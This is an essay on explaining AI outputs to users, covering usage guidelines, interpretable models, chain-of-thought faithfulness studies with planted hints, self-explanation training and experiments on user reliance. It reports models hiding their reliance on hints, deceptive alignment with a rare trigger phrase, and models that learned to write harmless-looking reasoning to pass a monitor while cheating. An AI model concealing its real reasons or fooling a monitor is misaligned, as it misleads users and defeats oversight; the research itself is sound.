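González Barman and colleagues make a similar argument by analogy with everyday technology. A driver has to know the rules of the road but doesn't have to be a mechanic, and nobody needs to know electrical engineering to use a light switch. In their view, users of language models mainly need to know what the models do well, where they fail and how to use them properly. Users can learn this from guidelines, without an explanation of any particular output.

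The proposed guidelines would cover which tasks to give a model, which prompts tend to produce errors, how to refine a prompt and how to verify the result. For example, someone who wants a summary of a long document should know that a model can take in only a limited amount of text and may miss part of the document. Users should watch for odd phrasing, contradictions and suspicious references. They should treat answers about health or law as a starting point and check important details with a professional.

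González Barman and colleagues also say that researchers should test whether the guidelines reduce the number and seriousness of mistakes without making the model a burden to use. The guidelines should suit particular users and tasks and appear in the interface itself. They should also be easy to understand and available in several languages, because poorer users often have fewer other sources to turn to.

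They offer this as a first sketch and leave testing to later research, so their claim that guidelines help users more than explanations do is still a prediction. Some of the advice would not help users catch a fluent mistake. If the person with the headache is wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe for them, the answer may contain no odd phrase or contradiction, and only the advice to ask a professional would protect them.

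The comparison with driving has weaknesses too. A driver who turns the wheel too far sees the result at once, while someone who follows bad advice may not discover the mistake for months. Drivers also depend on mechanics, crash tests and recalls, and don't need to understand engines because other people do. González Barman and colleagues accept part of this point, since they expect research on explainability to inform good guidelines.

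### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using an opaque model with a smaller explanation attached. If the explanation fully matched the model's computation, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell whether their case is one of those. An explanation can also predict the outputs well but be wrong about which factors the model uses. For example, a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record may look as if it uses race, because race is correlated with both in the data.

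Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates. The shorter model is also less prone to data-entry errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% with three.

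She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

Her evidence is strongest for data made up of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of offences. But a language model's input is free text, and a short list of rules can't answer everything a person might type. According to Keller and Eisenmann, some linguists and cognitive scientists nevertheless reject ever larger opaque models and argue for smaller, more interpretable ones.

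Rudin's argument applies fully when an organisation could use a simpler tool for the same job. A court has little reason to let a language model estimate the risk of arrest from a case file if three rules are just as accurate. A pharmacy could check prescriptions against a table of known interactions and use a language model only to put the result into plain words. The people affected would then get a complete account of the decision without anyone having to interpret a language model.

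### Unfamiliar questions and updated models

Users can rely on a model's record of accuracy instead of an explanation only while new cases resemble the tested ones. Rudin cites researchers who noticed that their neural network for reading x-rays was using the word "portable", printed on some images to indicate the type of machine. A model like this may do well until a hospital buys new equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google, using a proprietary model, showed the air quality as good, while other models rated it as dangerous and people reported ash on their cars.

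Averages can hide such failures. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of common questions about medicines but only 68% of unusual ones, and nine in ten questions are common. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. Someone who relies on this figure when asking an unusual question expects a 5% risk of error, but the actual risk is 32%.

Updates cause a related problem, because the old test results come from the old model. If a pharmacy chain repeated its tests on the new model and found no mistakes in 300 answers, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1% for questions like those in the test.

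Probably the best reason to want full interpretability is that someone who fully understood a model's mechanism could predict what the model would do in cases nobody has tested. So far, though, partial knowledge of models' internals has not reliably made them more predictable, and an account of the mechanism would need revising after the model was updated.

In practice, users need to know where evidence is lacking. Ehsan and Riedl compare this knowledge to a map of the spots in a home that WiFi doesn't reach, which is useful even to people who know nothing about radio. An independent source can also help users find these gaps. During the wildfires, people could have consulted the Environmental Protection Agency's free air quality index, which Rudin considers well tested. However, a map can show only the gaps that somebody has already found.

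### Advice that has no accuracy figure

Many questions that people ask language models have no single right answer. Advice to a tenant about whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer, for example, has no error rate, and nobody could validate it the way London would validate a diagnostic system. The argument for smaller explanations is weaker for such questions because validation is one of its main supports.

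Seeing the mechanism behind the advice might not help the tenant. A trace linking the advice to features for "tenancy" and "compromise" would not show whether the advice was good. The tenant needs reasons to weigh, such as what the claim is worth and what going to court would cost. Hatherley and colleagues complain that research on explainable AI has neglected such justifications and focused on describing how systems reach their outputs.

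Parts of the advice may also be easy to check. Ehsan and Riedl suggest breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can verify, and they report that challenging a model with further questions has helped people tell whether to trust its answer. The tenant could ask the model for the claim deadline and then check it elsewhere. A wrong answer would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the advice, but a right one would be weaker evidence for trusting it, since a model can know the deadline and still misjudge the offer. If the sum is large, a second opinion from a lawyer would help the tenant more than studying the model.

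### Reasons as a matter of respect

Reasons can matter to people who have no practical use for them. If a bank refuses a loan without explanation, the applicant can't tell whether the decision was considered or arbitrary, and can't respond to it. Some political philosophers call this domination, meaning that one party can interfere arbitrarily in another's life. London agrees that explanations can help here, because they let people see that an expert's decision was not arbitrary.

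Explanations also show respect for the people a decision affects, and accuracy doesn't serve that purpose. A bank could be right about every applicant and still owe each of them a reason. But respect does not seem to require explaining the full mechanism either. The applicant is owed the actual grounds for the decision, from an organisation prepared to defend them. A printout of 30 million features would hardly be more respectful than no explanation. If the bank cannot find out why its model refused someone, it has a reason not to leave such decisions to that model.

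The claim is weaker for users, because an assistant that answers a question about ibuprofen has no power over the person who asked, who is free to ignore the answer. Respect here mainly requires honesty, including about whether a stated reason played any part in producing the answer.

### What someone must know on users' behalf

Users may need somebody to understand a model without needing to understand it themselves, just as drivers need mechanics but do not need to know how to repair a car. The argument from purposes is only about what users must know, so it is not an argument against interpretability research.

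| Purpose | What the user or affected person needs | What someone else has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an output | Where the model is accurate, and how to check it | How it behaves on unusual inputs, and whether it has hidden faults |
| Correcting an error | A way to rephrase, report or undo | What caused the error, and whether a repair worked |
| Contesting a decision | The factors behind that decision | Whether the same factors treat other people unfairly |
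| Learning | Reasons and sources | Whether the model repeats the same mistake to many people |

Hidden faults are the clearest example. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on a model's outward behaviour are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. Ordinary use might not expose such a fault either. Suppose a certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour and appears in one conversation in a million. A tester who runs 100,000 ordinary conversations has about a 90% chance of never encountering the phrase. Even millions of good conversations without the phrase would not show how the model behaves when it appears. An auditor with access to the model's internals could also look for the fault there, although current methods could miss it too.

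Auditors can also do useful work without understanding the full mechanism. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. A full mechanistic understanding of their behaviour over long tasks is far beyond current methods, so studying a few critical mechanisms, such as those for following harmful instructions, is a more realistic near-term aim. For legal compliance, the paper puts more weight on reconstructing an agent's inputs, actions, approvals and results than on showing its chain of thought. If an agent books the wrong flight, this record can show whether the traveller entered the wrong date or the agent changed it.

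This division of knowledge works only if someone does the testing and passes on the results. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of language models in emergencies, describes a lack of knowledge at nearly every stage between developer and user. Buyers can't get the information they need, and sellers may not understand the technology in their own products. Engineers may assume that a model works because a company like Microsoft or Meta released it. A patient who takes lithium can rely on trials that other people ran, but a user whose deployer has tested nothing has no such evidence to make up for not knowing how the model works.

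### Interpretability tools for non-experts

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people with no background in AI research look inside models with up to 405 billion parameters, using two interpretability methods. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the tokens they come closest to, so users can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into another, which users do by dragging a cell. In one example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" after the user drags in an activation from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

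The researchers randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. The PatchLens group reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. On a 13-question knowledge test, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens to 0.34 more. It is therefore unclear which tool taught people more, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

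The study shows that beginners can use these methods to explore their own questions, at least if they are already interested in how AI works, as these participants were. It does not show that this makes anyone better at using an assistant. The participants took the knowledge test only once, straight after the session, and the researchers did not observe how they used assistants afterwards. Both groups used a teaching tool, so the study can't show how either tool compares with using none.

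Participants in the PatchLens group also rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics. One of the largest gaps was on the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which users need to keep in mind when deciding whether to rely on an answer. The researchers did not statistically test the gaps on individual topics, so these gaps are only tentative evidence of overconfidence.

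Lincroft and colleagues note that other studies of such teaching have conflicting results. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging a model's answers. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations did not reduce people's acceptance of wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. Because the lesson covered both topics, it is unclear which one made people more suspicious of good advice.

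## What a model's own explanations reveal

Most users will never open a tool like PatchLens. If they want to know where an answer came from, they read what the assistant shows them or ask it "why?". Much of the explanation they get is text from the same model that produced the answer, so they need to know how far they can rely on that explanation.

### What the assistant shows

A chat user can receive four things that look like explanations: an answer to "why?", a chain of thought, cited sources and a statement of confidence. The answer to "why?" is a self-explanation, which the model usually writes after answering the original question. The chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public, can read its chain of thought in full. A company that offers a model through its own app decides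 whether users see the whole text, a summary or nothing. Users who see a summary have to rely on both the summary and the reasoning behind it.

Sources are easier to check. Sarkar calls the links that Microsoft Copilot gives to web pages true explanations, because they come from a mechanism separate from the model and users can follow them. But a link doesn't show that the model used the page correctly, and a model can name a source without having retrieved anything. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it, but a search of either database would have shown that the case was invented.

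Users can learn little from a model's stated confidence without a record of how often its answers were right. If a model gives 200 answers with "90% confidence", about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, users should read its 90% as 75%. Few users ask enough questions or check enough answers to work this out themselves.

### What a faithful explanation has to get right

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a more exact standard for faithfulness. An explanation has to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output, but it doesn't have to mention every internal computation. The paper illustrates these conditions with a model that calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model's chain of thought finds the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

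Each step should affect the result. If researchers could replace a step with its opposite and the model still answered 30, that step did not contribute to the answer. The answer should also depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning should leave out nothing important. If the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line, the geometry in its chain of thought is not the real reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues would also like the steps to be logically sound, but they accept that a model can reason badly, in which case a faithful account would have to include its mistakes.

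The way models compute may make it difficult for them to explain their reasoning faithfully. A chain of thought presents one step after another, but a model does many things in parallel, so any single account would leave some of them out. For example, a model asked for 24 ÷ 3 might describe long division when it had recalled the result, recognised the 8 times table and computed the division all at once.

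### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of an answer, so they plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed a procedure that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used in 2025:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
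3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the answer relied on the hint.

The disclosure rate is then

switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and is acknowledged in the reasoning for 10 of those 40, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, because an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that made no difference.

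In at least one case, researchers have also looked inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the model wrote a derivation in several steps that went through an intermediate value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. The trace of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A user reading the derivation would have taken it as independent support for the hint.

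### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. They gave models example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same place, such as B. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong answers in detail.

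Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions in 2026. Text hints changed about a third of the answers, 10,276 in all, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

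| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

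The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most like ordinary conversation. People often tell an assistant what they or an expert believe, or refer to something it wrote earlier, but they seldom give it a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, 59% in one by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap with Chen and colleagues. The scoring method alone can change the result. Young's main scorer, the model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and put the rate for the professor hint at 53.9%. A second method first searched for key phrases, such as a statement that a professor believes something, and counted any match as an acknowledgement.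 It put the rate at 97.3%. Apparently the models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

All of Young's hints were wrong, which may also affect the rates. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

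Users who can't see the chain of thought learn much less. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young reads this as suppression, but a simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves little room for background. In either case, someone who saw only the reply would usually not find out about the hint.

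Researchers themselves often assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

### Evidence beyond planted hints

A model that always disclosed hints could still explain everything else poorly. The test may also overstate unfaithfulness, as Zaman and Srivastava warn. Barez and colleagues cite this warning but regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

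Another test changes the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The step seems to have had little effect, though such edits can be hard to interpret because a model may behave strangely when given text it would never have written.

Users can sometimes tell without any test that an explanation leaves something out. Arcuschin and colleagues documented models that made a mistake and later corrected it without comment. For instance, a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, a few lines later. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the 13 must have come from a computation the model didn't write down.

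Models may reason more faithfully on harder problems. A model can recall the square root of 144 without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to complete a long proof. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A reader can't easily tell these cases apart. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to do so by translating the model's internal states into words at each token and training a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

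Baker and colleagues found that a model's chain of thought can reveal cheating on tasks. But when training rewarded models for passing a check on their chain of thought, they learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Trying to make reasoning look better can therefore make it less informative, which gives developers a reason to monitor the text without training on it.

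Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. The researchers then pick a similar patient who differs in at most two features, such as age. A second model predicts the first model's judgement of that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

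(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

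But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the stated principle implied that it would let the car continue again.

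This is better evidence about normal use than tests with planted hints, because the cases come from real data and nobody tried to trick the models. Its main limits are that every question had two possible answers and that the predictors were language models, so it doesn't show how much human readers would learn.

### Whether a model can explain itself at all

Sarkar doubts that self-explanations explain the model at all. Because the model has no record of its earlier computation, Sarkar concludes that the text cannot reflect how the model produced its answer.

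Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt may lead to a better-argued answer, but the explanation is still predicted text with no special connection to the mechanism behind the answer. Sarkar therefore considers it deceptive design to present such text as an explanation to users who expect a real one.

The argument shows that self-explanations aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but it is less convincing as proof that they can't be. The model keeps no record, but it processes the original question again when it writes the explanation, and it may form many of the same internal representations. Even if it doesn't, it could be right about its own behaviour, as a well-informed observer could. The argument also applies less well to a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and is part of the text from which the model computes it.

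Mayne and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the claim. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

### Training models to describe their own computations

If models don't explain themselves reliably, developers might train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained small open models to do this. They found the correct explanations by experiment, so they could check every report against a measured result. For example, they gave Qwen3-8B a question with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy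 of the model to predict both from the original prompt.

On new questions, the trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% after training to explain Qwen. Predicting the effect of replacing some of the model's internal activations was harder. The trained copy was right 64.0% of the time, the Llama model 54.1% and the untrained model about 5%. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what individual features respond to, and again models explained themselves better than they explained other models.

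One weakness is that training changes a model. The trained copy was describing the original Qwen, but its own behaviour might have changed. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the trained copy no longer behaved like the original. Although all the training examples described the old behaviour, the copy's explanations matched its own new behaviour in 79% of such cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories and 63% for refusals of requests. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

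Guo and colleagues then changed activations inside the model. Changes that shifted its answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the constraint on behaviour. This is the most direct evidence against Sarkar's argument, because it suggests that the explanation drew on some of the same internal states as the answer. However, the evidence only concerns whether removing a hint would change the answer.

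In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and oddities in real conversations rather than responses to planted hints. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a line of code that picks a random number. Its explanation said that the function, given 10 and 2, returns values from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. The code called the two inputs "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the mistake.

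Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on planted hints that were not used in their training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

The results were worse when models were trained to answer the open question users actually ask, which is why the model did something. The models' explanations in their own words helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

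Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of special self-knowledge. A second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. This conflicts with the findings of Li and colleagues and of Mayne and colleagues, and the disagreement remains unresolved. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give a reason for caution about earlier claims. They found that simple classifiers using only the input text could match the models' results in some well-known experiments where models had seemed to report on their own internal states. In another type of experiment, where models had to notice when researchers altered their activations, four open models often reported such tampering when the researchers had changed only the prompt. The models may therefore have been detecting that something was unusual rather than observing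 their own states.

The accuracy of a model's report matters more to users than whether the model introspects. If a second model can explain the first equally well, a company could offer explanations from a model that had no part in the answer, which may be an advantage. For now, the training results come mostly from research versions of open models. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

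### Reasons that help without being the cause

An explanation can be useful even if it misstates how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can compare the textbook reasoning with the patient's symptoms and judge whether the diagnosis is sound. Barez and colleagues add that such an explanation may invite too much trust and hide systematic errors.

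Similarly, suppose an assistant tells a person on a blood thinner to avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk, but it actually gave that answer because post-training taught it to advise against any medicine when the user takes a prescription drug. The explanation is unfaithful, but the person can still confirm the risk with a pharmacist and make a good decision without knowing what caused the answer.

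It could matter for their next question, though. If they asked about a different medicine, the assistant might advise against that too, whether or not the combination was dangerous, and they might go without a treatment they need. Users need the stated reasons to be faithful if they rely on them to predict the assistant's later advice, but not if they check each piece of advice separately.

A true but one-sided explanation is more dangerous. Suppose the person had written that they were fairly sure ibuprofen was fine, and the assistant agreed because of that remark. Its explanation might mention only that ibuprofen is sold without prescription and works well for headaches, and the person would find both statements true if they checked. A faithful explanation would tell them that the assistant had merely followed their own opinion, which would give them good reason to ask a pharmacist. Young's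 figures suggest that they can't count on getting one, because the models acknowledged relying on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases where it changed their answer.

The person can run a rough version of the hint test by asking the question again in a new conversation, without giving an opinion. If the assistant now warns against ibuprofen, its first answer deserves little trust. If it gives the same answer, the person has learned less, because the answer could still be wrong for another reason.

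Users can also ask for the best arguments against taking the drug. Sarkar proposes that when a user asks for an explanation, the assistant should automatically state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer. Given the newer evidence, a more accurate statement would be that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. The arguments would be more valuable than this notice, since a list of reasons against ibuprofen would probably include bleeding.

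## How explanations change users' judgement

A list of reasons for and against taking ibuprofen is useful if it leads to a better decision. Researchers can test whether it does without knowing whether the explanation is faithful. They give participants questions with a model's answers, some of them wrong, and show only some participants an explanation. Then they compare how often each group accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

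Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, while appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A good explanation should therefore widen the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates equally only makes users more trusting.

### More correct decisions at a higher cost

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. Without an explanation, users accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

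| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 74 |

The explanation leads to eight more correct decisions, which would make it a success in a study that measured only accuracy, but the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Someone who rejects a right answer might waste ten minutes looking it up, while someone who accepts a wrong one might take a harmful drug. If accepting a wrong answer counts as 5 units of harm and rejecting a right one counts as 1, the total harm rises from 24 + 10 × 5 = 74 to 12 + 14 × 5 = 82 with the explanation.

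The explanation prevents 12 of the cheaper mistakes and adds 4 of the expensive ones, so it pays only if an expensive mistake costs less than three times as much as a cheap one. The general formula for this break-even ratio is

(share of answers that are right × rise in acceptance of right answers) ÷ (share that are wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

which here gives (0.8 × 15) ÷ (0.2 × 20) = 3. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would be about 14 if users reacted in the same way. An explanation that does harm with a mediocre model may therefore be worth having with a better one, unless the mistakes are very serious.

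### Experiments before chatbots

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one experiment on spotting deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will improve their results, even if they understand nothing about it.

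Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people in each group completed the task. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

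On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the confidence score alone and 88% accurate when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its recommendation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books on their own, which may have taught them to rely on it less.

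People might use a model better if they could see its calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that used a simple formula. The formula had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw it or didn't. All versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

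People who saw the two-input formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input version with the formula hidden, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

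A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States, produced the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but this effect essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Based on this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the combination even though it was on the screen.

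The researchers inferred the overload from people's behaviour and did not measure it directly. But it fits their finding that, in the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-input formula made the worst price estimates of anyone using the model. The researchers also point out that they could design the trap because they could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. Transparency helped specialists find the fault in advance but made it harder for users to notice it in a particular case.

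Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

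Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone took the most effort, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions for the same path, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, so overreliance was partly a decision about effort. When the path turned blue where it had crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

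A language model's false explanation rarely contains an error as obvious as a path through a wall. If an assistant wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner and gives a fluent paragraph of reasons, the user has to check each reason, much as people had to trace the written directions step by step. A link that opened the medicine's leaflet at the warning about blood thinners would make the error easier to spot, as the highlighted path did. Ehsan and Riedl list information that is "onerous to verify" as one reason explanation systems have failed to help their users.

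### Longer explanations and confidence

Language models can easily make any explanation longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see, from the probabilities it assigned to tokens.

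The researchers measured users' calibration and discrimination. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often the answers are right. They discriminate well if they give right answers higher confidence ratings than wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, someone who rates every answer at 60% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

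To measure discrimination, the researchers compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75 to 78% of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher in only 59 to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These readers were also overconfident on the exam questions. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

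In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", without reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination scores were 54% for long explanations and 57% for the version without reasons.

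Phrases expressing doubt did lower people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then used these responses to simulate an assistant whose answers included "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved calibration and discrimination, but people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is more useful to people who can check the answer elsewhere, for example with a pharmacist, than to people who can only guess.

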